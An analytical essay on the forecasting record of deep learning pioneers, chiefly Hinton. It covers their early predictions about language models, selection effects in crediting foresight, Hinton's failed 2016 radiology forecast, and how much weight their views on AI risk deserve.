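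His example was an unfinished sentence saying that Stephen Harper, the Canadian prime minister, suspended parliament because he wanted to avoid the danger of something. Grammar allows thousands of endings. An admirer of Harper would probably finish the sentence differently from an opponent, so predicting the ending well requires information about Canadian politics and about the writer. This is a strong argument, and people still use versions of it to explain why language models seem to understand things.

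Hinton then told the students that they were "still a long way" from this level of understanding, but that machine learning would get there eventually, whereas programming rules by hand never would. The first claim was true, and the second has held up well. But he gave no date, and he did not say that making a next-word predictor larger would be the way to get there.

Two years later Hinton (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, explained why he thought these networks suited language. To produce the second half of a sentence, a model has to store information about the grammar, meaning, tone and accent of the first half, which he guessed might take 100 bits. A hidden Markov model, the usual tool in speech recognition, is in exactly one of N states at a time, so it can store only log₂ N bits. Storing 100 bits would take 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. A recurrent network spreads its memory over many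 units, so 100 units that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns.

He also tested the text network with a made-up verb. It wrote "Sheila thrunges", but after "People thrunge" its most likely next character was a space, so it had learned that a verb with a plural subject takes no "s". The network had learned grammar but very little about the world, and he described it soberly, saying that it knew a lot about syntax and had many "weak semantic associations", such as one between Plato and Wittgenstein.

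In the same lecture, Hinton noted that recurrent networks improved faster than other methods as the amount of text grew, and said this would make them "very hard to beat". They stayed ahead for about four years, until transformers beat them. Hinton was right that the method that improved fastest with more text would win, but that method turned out to be the transformer, a different kind of neural network.

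### Conversation as a series of predictions

Mikolov stated the connection between prediction and conversation more directly. Mikolov (2012), in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, a talk at Google that April, called language modelling "an artificial intelligence problem" and observed that the Turing test is, in principle, a case of it. A model that has read a conversation so far should give a high probability to a correct reply. If the reply consists of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, then

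P(reply | conversation) = P(w₁ | conversation) × P(w₂ | conversation, w₁) × …

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, so a perfect next-word predictor could hold a perfectly convincing conversation. This mathematical fact doesn't show that training a real network will ever produce such a predictor, and Mikolov didn't claim that it would.

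Mikolov did have the kind of graph that gwern later said he couldn't remember seeing. Adding a recurrent network to a counting model reduced the average surprise per word by 3.7% when both learned from 223,000 words, and by 8.7% when they learned from 36 million. The advantage grew with the data as long as the network grew too. When Mikolov kept the network at 20 hidden units, the advantage seemed to vanish as he added text. Someone who trusted these curves in 2012 had a reason to build much bigger language models. But the curves showed only that prediction improved, not when a model might start answering questions sensibly.

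Mikolov himself was cautious about that. After listing his successes, including a speech recogniser whose error rate fell from 17.2% to 14.5%, he asked whether they were any closer to "intelligent language models". He ended by saying that even recurrent networks could not efficiently describe many simple patterns in language.

The most explicit prediction about meaning was negative. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) reported work done in Toronto, where Hinton taught. Alex Graves trained an LSTM with seven layers and about 21 million weights on 96 million bytes of Wikipedia, including its formatting codes. In his slides for a talk of the same title, he reported a score of 1.42 bits per character, with 1.33 on validation text, which was held back from training.

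Graves's network scored 1.42 on its training text. On new text, it scored 1.67 with its weights fixed and 1.33 when it could keep learning as it read. An article that mentions the novelist Italo Calvino once is likely to mention him again, so the second mention is easier to predict if the network has adjusted to the first. *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2016) lists both 1.67 and 1.33 when comparing the network with later ones. The best specialised compression program scored 1.28, still slightly better than Graves's network.

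The network generated pages that looked like Wikipedia, with headings, lists, dates and invented web addresses. The pages were full of references to missiles because the last complete article it had processed was about intercontinental ballistic missiles. Graves admitted that the text made no sense beyond short phrases. He thought a larger network or more data might make it more realistic, but it seemed to him "futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine that had never been exposed to the sensory world.

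Many philosophers would have agreed with Graves, and some still hold that the words of a machine trained only on text mean nothing to the machine. But his prediction that such a machine could not write text that makes sense to readers failed within seven years, when GPT-3 learned from text alone and wrote coherent essays. When Graves made the prediction, he knew as much as anyone about generating text with neural networks and had just built one of the best text predictors of the time.

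### Translation came early

Research on neural translation grew quickly in 2014. In June, Bengio's group posted *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, which used a neural network to help a conventional translation system choose between phrases. The network's vocabulary was limited to the 15,000 most frequent words in each language, which covered about 93% of the text.

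Three months later Sutskever, Vinyals and Le had a network do the whole translation. The usual score for this is BLEU, which compares a translation with one by a person. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares of its single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the human version, then

BLEU = 100 × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

with a penalty for translations that are too short. Shares of 70%, 45%, 30% and 20%, for example, give a score of about 37.

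| English to French, 2014 | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network reading the sentence forwards | 26.17 |
| One network reading it backwards | 30.59 |
| Conventional baseline | 33.30 |
| Five networks together | 34.81 |
| Baseline, with the five networks choosing among its suggestions | 36.5 |
| Best existing system | 37.0 |

Reading the English backwards helped because it put the first English words next to the first French ones, so the network had some short connections to learn before the long ones. Even so, a single network did worse than the conventional baseline. Sutskever and his coauthors had to average five networks to beat it, and the best existing system still did better. But their method was new and contained almost no knowledge of grammar or translation. Each network had 384 million weights and trained for about ten days.

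Sutskever, Vinyals and Le were surprised too. They wrote that they had been convinced the network would fail on long sentences, and it didn't. They predicted that the approach would do well on other tasks that turn one sequence into another, given enough training data, and noted that answering a question is such a task. This was a good forecast, since within a year Vinyals and Le had trained a similar network on film subtitles and helpdesk chats, and it could hold a simple conversation. However, the three were thinking of a separate network for each task, trained on its own examples.

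In 2022, Hinton told VentureBeat that he had expected this progress in translation to take much longer: "I thought that would be many more years." This is a recollection, but it doesn't flatter him. Few people were better placed to predict the progress, since he was working at Google when it happened, the network came from his former student, and he had co-written the 2011 paper on generating text.

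Later systems surprised Hinton even more. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*, he had not thought that text like ChatGPT's would be possible in his lifetime. On the day he won the prize, he recalled that most people in AI had been confident that neural networks would never learn to understand natural language, "and they were wrong", as the Canadian radio station CJME reported. Hinton was right that it would happen, but he expected it to take much longer than it did, whereas most of the pioneers' dated forecasts were too early.

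### Thoughts as vectors

The translation result changed Hinton's expectations. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le's network squeezed each English sentence into 8,000 numbers before it wrote any French. Sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers, and switching from the active to the passive voice made little difference. Hinton began to call such a list, or vector, a "thought vector". In 2013 Mikolov and others at Google had shown that arithmetic on word vectors could capture simple analogies:

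Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome.

If one vector can stand for a whole thought, then reasoning might be a matter of learning which thoughts tend to follow others. In May 2015 Hinton told the *Guardian* that computers would have common sense within a decade, and that Google was close to algorithms capable of logic and natural conversation. By May 2025 chatbots could discuss almost anything and answered most everyday questions sensibly, although they still made some silly mistakes. "Common sense" is too vague to judge strictly, but most people would say he was right. This is probably his best forecast about language with a date attached, although he made it a few months after the period in question. By then the translation result had surprised him, and he deserves credit for changing his mind quickly.

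The idea of using one vector per sentence did less well. A network that has to fit both a five-word sentence and a fifty-word one into the same 8,000 numbers is likely to lose details of the longer one, and Bengio's group found that its own early translator did worse on long sentences. The group introduced attention to address this. Hinton was right that vectors could represent meaning, but today's models keep a separate vector for each word or word fragment, rather than one for each thought.

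LeCun and Bengio were also optimistic about language in these years. LeCun's 2014 list of the coming decade's biggest applications included language understanding and dialogue. In their *Nature* review of May 2015, he, Bengio and Hinton wrote that deep learning would have a large impact on natural language understanding over the next few years. They were right, since Google was using a neural network to improve its search results by 2019. They named the next field that deep learning would transform, after speech and images, but did not describe a machine that could do nearly any task people can put into words.

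### Did anyone predict today's language models?

Nobody considered here made the full prediction, before the end of 2015, that a large enough network trained to predict the next word would learn to converse, write programs and reason. The table shows each person's closest statement.

| Who | What the network learns to do | What greater size would bring | Abilities expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | Predict the next character | Possibly much better performance | Understanding, if prediction became good enough |
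| Hinton, 2011 | Predict the next word | Not discussed | Understanding, eventually |
| Mikolov, 2012 | Predict the next word | Better prediction, with more text | Conversation, in principle |
| Graves, 2013 | Predict the next character | Perhaps more realistic text | No meaningful language from text alone |
| Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014 | Translate sentences | Not discussed | Other tasks, such as question answering |
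| Hinton, 2015 | Turn sentences into vectors | Not discussed | Conversation and common sense |

The pioneers' predictions about language did not include programming. The closest work was an October 2014 experiment in which Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever trained an LSTM to read very short programs and predict their printed output. That was a step towards reasoning about code, but they did not forecast that a network would write software for people.

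Hinton's 2011 lecture and his paper that year with Sutskever and Martens, taken together, came closest. They contain the training task, the suggestion that brute force might be enough to improve performance on it, and the argument that very good prediction requires understanding. They leave out any date, any estimate of the computing power needed, and the most surprising fact about modern language models, that one network trained once on general text can do thousands of different jobs when asked. In 2011 nearly everyone assumed that each job would need its own training.

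Hinton and Sutskever don't seem to have believed the combined argument themselves at the time. If they had, Hinton would not have expected good neural translation to take many more years, and Sutskever would not have called unsupervised learning "mysterious" in 2015, four years after training a network to predict Wikipedia. It is still fair to defend Hinton as a scientist, since inventors rarely foresee what people will do with their inventions.

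## Whether vindication shows skill at forecasting

People seldom spell out why success with neural networks should make the pioneers good guides to the future. The argument seems to be this:

1. The pioneers foresaw the success of deep learning when most of their field did not.
2. That took skill at judging where AI was heading.
3. The same skill applies to the questions they speak about now, such as whether AI will replace workers or escape human control.
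4. Their forecasts about those questions therefore deserve more weight than other people's.

Some people find this persuasive. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* mentions a friend of its author who was unconvinced by arguments about AI's dangers until Hinton spoke up in May 2023.

The conclusion depends on all three claims before it, so moderate doubt about each leads to greater doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gave the first claim a 70% chance, and each later claim a 70% chance if the earlier ones were true, would give all three together only a 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance of being true.

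### Who gets credit for foresight

The pioneers backed the right approach but did not say when it would succeed. Many others backed it too, including the enthusiasts of the 1980s who got their dates wrong by a decade or two, and few of them became famous for foresight.

Schmidhuber has complained for years that credit for deep learning went to the wrong people. In June 2015 he published a critique of the *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, accusing them of citing one another heavily and leaving out earlier researchers. These included Alexey Ivakhnenko, whose group in Kyiv was training networks with several layers in 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finn who published the mathematical core of backpropagation in 1970. After Hinton won the Nobel Prize, Schmidhuber called it a prize for plagiarism.

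Schmidhuber has a personal stake, because his own work features prominently among the contributions he considers neglected. Plagiarism is also a much more serious charge than leaving out references, and Hinton has acknowledged that several groups invented backpropagation. But Schmidhuber is right that the earlier work existed. A reputation for foresight depends on prizes and publicity as well as on what someone believed and when. If working on deep networks when they were unfashionable shows foresight, Ivakhnenko showed it two decades before Hinton's 1986 paper. He died in 2007, five years before ImageNet made such networks famous, and hardly anyone outside the field knows his name.

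### Ten approaches and one winner

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers each devote a career to one of ten rival approaches, with 100 on each, and nobody has any idea which approach will win. When one approach wins, its 100 supporters can truthfully say they believed in it all along, while nine-tenths of the field worked on something else. They look like visionaries, although by assumption none of them has any forecasting skill. This is a selection effect, because we hear from the 100 whose approach won and forget the 900 who were just as devoted to the others.

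Now suppose that some people do have skill. Of the 1,000 researchers, 100 are good judges who pick the winner half the time, and the other 900 pick it a tenth of the time, as they would by chance. The winning approach then has

100 × 0.5 = 50 skilled supporters and 900 × 0.1 = 90 unskilled ones,

so the chance that a vindicated supporter is skilled is

50 / (50 + 90) ≈ 36%.

Before the result, the chance that a forecaster was skilled was 10%. Being proved right more than tripled that chance, so it is evidence of skill, but nearly two-thirds of the people who turned out to be right were just lucky.

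The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as this table shows.

| Change to the example | Chance that a vindicated supporter is skilled |
|---|---|
| No change | 36% |
| Only 1% of researchers are skilled | 5% |
| Skilled researchers pick the winner 20% of the time | 18% |
| There are only two approaches, which skilled researchers judge correctly 90% of the time and others 50% | 17% |
| The winner was so unpopular that unskilled researchers picked it only 2% of the time | 74% |

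The last row is the most favorable to the pioneers. Neural networks were unpopular around 2000, so someone who followed the crowd would not have chosen them. But the figure in that row is correct only if everyone without skill follows the crowd, and some people enjoy being in the minority. Suppose that 200 of the 900 unskilled researchers are contrarians, and a quarter of them choose this approach. The approach then has 50 skilled supporters, 50 contrarians and 14 others, and the chance that a supporter is skilled falls to 44%.

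More successes would also strengthen the evidence of skill, if they were independent. In the original example, a researcher who picked two winners in a row would have a 74% chance of being skilled. Neural networks succeeded at speech, photographs and translation, but their supporters had made one bet on a general method, so these successes are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were close colleagues, so their being right does not count as three independent successes either.

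Biased selections of examples seem to influence people even when they know about the bias. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues showed some people only successful companies founded by college dropouts, and others only successful companies founded by graduates. All the participants then bet on a new company. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still influenced their bets.

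### Bold forecasts that come true

Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of poor judgement. The selection example assumes instead that being right is always some evidence of skill.

In a simplified version of their reasoning, two forecasters see the same evidence that an industry will grow 8 percentage points faster than usual. Such evidence is half signal and half noise, so the best forecast is 4 points. The sensible forecaster predicts 4, and the one who overreacts predicts 8. Over many such forecasts, the overreacting forecaster has twice the average squared error of the sensible one. But on the rare occasion when growth is 8 points above normal, only the forecaster who overreacts will have predicted it.

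Denrell and Fang tested this on forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in a *Wall Street Journal* survey of about 50 economists. For outcomes more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, they counted how often each economist had made a similarly extreme forecast (FT Alphaville, *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?*, 2011). The economists who got more of these right were less accurate overall. One correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, and had the worst overall record. His forecasts were wrong by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, 2013).

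Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, the economist who came closest in the last round of the survey. Sohn had correctly predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A post on the markets blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data were too few and that the reported correlation of 0.53 between extreme successes and average error may be partly built into the measure. Someone who makes many extreme forecasts will have more extreme successes and more large errors, however good their judgement is. The criticism is fair, but it matters less to someone deciding whom to trust, because a list of spectacular successes is a poor guide to overall accuracy either way.

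Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, a second always guessed the long-run average, and a third added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. The table gives the three forecasters' average errors.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
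|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always guesses the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Adds 2.5 to the best forecast | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The forecaster who always exaggerates is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. In those cases chance had usually pushed the result upwards, so the exaggeration was about right. People who asked after 2012 or 2022 who had predicted the rise of neural networks were likewise judging forecasters only on an extreme outcome. Anyone who had predicted a breakthrough every year since 1985 would have done well on that test.

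The comparison with economists is imperfect because the pioneers built the networks whose success they expected, whereas economists in a survey don't produce inflation. Denrell distinguishes tasks such as trading, where luck matters a great deal, from sprinting, where nobody wins an Olympic final by luck. Luck matters less in designing and training a network than in predicting when it will beat its rivals, so the pioneers' prizes are strong evidence of scientific ability but much weaker evidence of forecasting ability.

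Denrell and Fang's field data also come from economic forecasts, not technology forecasts. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who once predicted the rise of a disruptive technology, but that is an inference from the Denrell and Fang model.

### Earlier founders of AI as forecasters

Other AI researchers had already become authorities by building things that many people had thought impossible. In the 1950s Herbert Simon helped write programs that proved theorems, and both he and Minsky later won the Turing Award. To research *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* for a charitable funder, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and traced many early forecasts to their original sources.

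In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

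A reputation for bad forecasting can be as unreliable as one for foresight. Muehlhauser found that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained so many errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing, that he may well have been telling the truth.

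The best-known founders were among the least accurate forecasters, and less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so the largest group was right.

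Some eminent people did better, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1963 he wrote that research on simulated networks of neurons had "a long-range future" but that he did not expect spectacular results within ten or twenty years unless neuroscience made a breakthrough. This was an excellent forecast because it favored neural networks in the long run and ruled out early success. But it gave only the earliest plausible date, and neural networks took about fifty years to succeed. It is also a single good forecast that Muehlhauser found by searching history, so the selection effect applies to Shannon too.

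In a 1961 discussion, Minsky said he would bet that computers could eventually read handwriting faster than people. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The neural network pioneers also gave no dates for most of what they predicted before 2012.

Muehlhauser's favourite early sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of the AI methods of the day were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, although AI researchers mostly ignored them. He admitted that he would never know how the criticisms read to someone who didn't know what happened next, so hindsight bias may have improved his opinion of them.

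He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from an often-cited collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI. About 70% of them came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 that included Legg. The collection grew out of the one that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, so their finding that experts favour dates about twenty years away may reflect a particular social circle more than AI experts in general.

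Over twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a much larger sample, 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. The forecasts were no more accurate than chance, and the more specialised experts tended to do worse, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Tetlock's result makes it hard to assume that knowing a subject well brings skill at forecasting it, though AI researchers may know more about neural networks than political experts do about revolutions.

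### The radiology forecast

Hinton made a prediction about radiology in November 2016, four years after ImageNet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto. He considered it "just completely obvious", The New Republic reports, "that within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." *Is the Singularity Near?*, a page on a website about medical scanning, gives a fuller quotation, in which he also compares a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

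Joshua Gans, an economist in the audience, remembers how confident Hinton sounded. Bengio and Sutton were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected. Gans found the argument compelling too, because networks had recently become very good at recognising images and would be trained on far more scans than any doctor would see.

Hinton gave a date, and his wording implied a high probability. If "completely obvious" means 95%, the five-year version has a Brier score of about 0.90, worse than the 0.25 for someone who said 50%. The ten-year version is weaker and has a deadline of November 2026. In the discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one forum user proposed testing it by whether deep learning could by then replace radiologists completely, setting aside rules that require a trained physician.

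Radiologists have prospered instead. The number working in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in March 2026 employers were advertising 4,333 jobs, which took an average of 130 days to fill. Gans reports a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. By May 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business.

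Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists. Hospitals could have kept employing radiologists even if it did, so employment alone can't show whether he was right. Gans separates this prediction from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on what radiologists do all day. Hinton knew much less about that than about deep learning.

The prediction about ability also did poorly, though not as badly. In 2025 most AI tools for radiology looked for one condition in one kind of scan, according to the writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes. A hospital might need dozens of tools to cover a modest part of a day's work, and someone still had to choose among them. But AI was already very useful on certain narrow tasks. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support increased the number of cancers found by 29% and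 cut the number of readings by 44%, though radiologists still read every scan.

Reading scans is also only about a third of a radiologist's work. The rest includes supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. Suppose AI halves the time that reading takes. The total time per case then falls by a sixth. US caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and at that rate of growth hospitals would need

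1.25 × 5/6 ≈ 1.04 times

as many radiologists as before, which is slightly more. Even if AI did all the reading, they would need 1.25 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83 times as many. That would be a serious loss of jobs, but nowhere near the end of the profession.

Legal and financial constraints slow the change further. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the US government's health insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Private insurers are wary because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. These constraints don't have much to do with neural networks, so Hinton's expertise gave him no particular advantage in predicting them. Ng made a similar mistake two years earlier when he forecast how people would search the internet.

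Gans and his coauthors looked into what radiologists do. Their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) lists five jobs that people would still have in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and deciding when to overrule the machine. It leaves open whether radiologists would do them. The three economists, who had studied the work, therefore gave a better forecast than one of the technology's inventors.

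Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had failed to make clear that he meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). But The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* describes him as admitting that he had concentrated too narrowly on image analysis, which would be an error of thought rather than of wording.

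Some evidence from the time supports Hinton's account. Four months after the Toronto conference, Hinton (2017), in *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk*, described a network that judged eye disease from pictures of the retina about as well as most doctors. He probably had this kind of success in image analysis in mind. But a machine's ability to do a third of a radiologist's job is not a good reason to stop training radiologists.

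Hinton's claim to have been right about the direction is weaker, because it has no date and the direction has changed. In 2016 he thought machines would make radiologists unnecessary, and by 2025 he expected machines to make them faster and more accurate. Both predictions involve more AI in hospitals, but a medical student choosing a career needs to know which one to expect. A doctor in training wrote in the New Republic that they knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

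Neither one bad forecast nor the ImageNet result can show how good a forecaster Hinton is. The year before the bad forecast, he predicted that computers would acquire common sense within a decade, and that turned out about right. The two forecasts suggest that knowing how networks work helps more with predicting what they can do than with predicting what hospitals, governments and customers will do with them.

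### The same vindication and opposite views

A simpler problem for the argument from vindication is that the three Turing Award winners disagree about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did Sutskever and Legg. LeCun did not sign it, and in 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that such fears were "complete B.S." In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years.

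Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all backed neural networks through the same unpopular years and shared the 2018 Turing Award. If that record doubles the weight of Hinton's opinion, it must also double the weight of LeCun's. Their vindication can therefore justify giving their opinions more weight than other people's, but it can't help anyone decide which of them to believe when they disagree.

More of the pioneers are worried about AI than not, but that is weak evidence because the sample is only six or so famous scientists, several of whom worked together. Schmidhuber would also count with LeCun among the unworried, since he told the *Guardian* in 2023 that people should not fear AI.

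Examining their reasons makes more sense. A contributor to the discussion of *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* cites a 2023 interview in which Hinton said he changed his mind while working on a learning method inspired by the brain, when he came to believe that backpropagation was better than any such method. If that is right, machines might overtake people sooner than he had thought. This is a serious technical argument, but his earlier success gives it little support, because he had originally chosen neural networks for their resemblance to the brain and was now worried that they learned differently from it.

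### Why the pioneers still deserve some weight

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* recommends that people give the three pioneers more weight than most other sources on the dangers of AI, but less than they would give leading experts on most other problems. It compares the pioneers with the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb would do. Those physicists had a tested theory, but nobody has one for the behaviour of machines more intelligent than people. The essay also notes that by 2023 the pioneers knew less about the details of the newest models than the researchers building them. These are good reasons for modesty, but they apply at least as strongly to philosophers, economists and politicians who are confident that nothing will go wrong.

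The selection example gives a rough idea of how much difference vindication should make. Take someone who starts with a 2% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and hears Hinton say 15%, the middle of his range. Suppose they follow him to the extent that they think he is skilled, and otherwise keep their own view. If they gave him only the 10% chance of skill that any researcher has in the example, their estimate would rise to

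0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.3%.

With the 36% that vindication justifies, it would be

0.36 × 15% + 0.64 × 2% ≈ 6.7%.

If they then gave equal weight to LeCun, whose answer they took as roughly zero, the two opinions would average 7.5% and their own estimate would fall back to about 4%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that vindication can reasonably double someone's estimate and that one equally vindicated colleague who disagrees can undo most of the increase.

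Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and he has said that his life's work may turn out to be a disaster. Few scientists have an obvious motive to say that, which makes his honesty more credible, though honest people also make bad forecasts, as he did in Toronto. He is also willing to admit mistakes, and someone who can say that he was wrong about radiologists or translation may also notice if he is wrong about extinction.

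Combining the forecasts of many experts usually works better than relying on one. *Predicting Experimental Results* describes a study in which 208 academic experts predicted the effects of 15 treatments in an online experiment. Their average forecast correlated 0.77 with the actual effects and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, because one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. The experts were predicting the results of a single experiment, so the finding may not hold for events decades away. But it is a reason to treat Hinton's estimate as one useful opinion among many, and to want the opinions of people who never worked with him.

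A warning can also deserve attention without being a good forecast. If Hinton says that extinction has a 15% chance and the true figure is 3%, his estimate is five times too high, but a 3% chance would still justify a lot of work to prevent it. In his radiology forecast, by contrast, Hinton asked people to act as though one outcome were certain.
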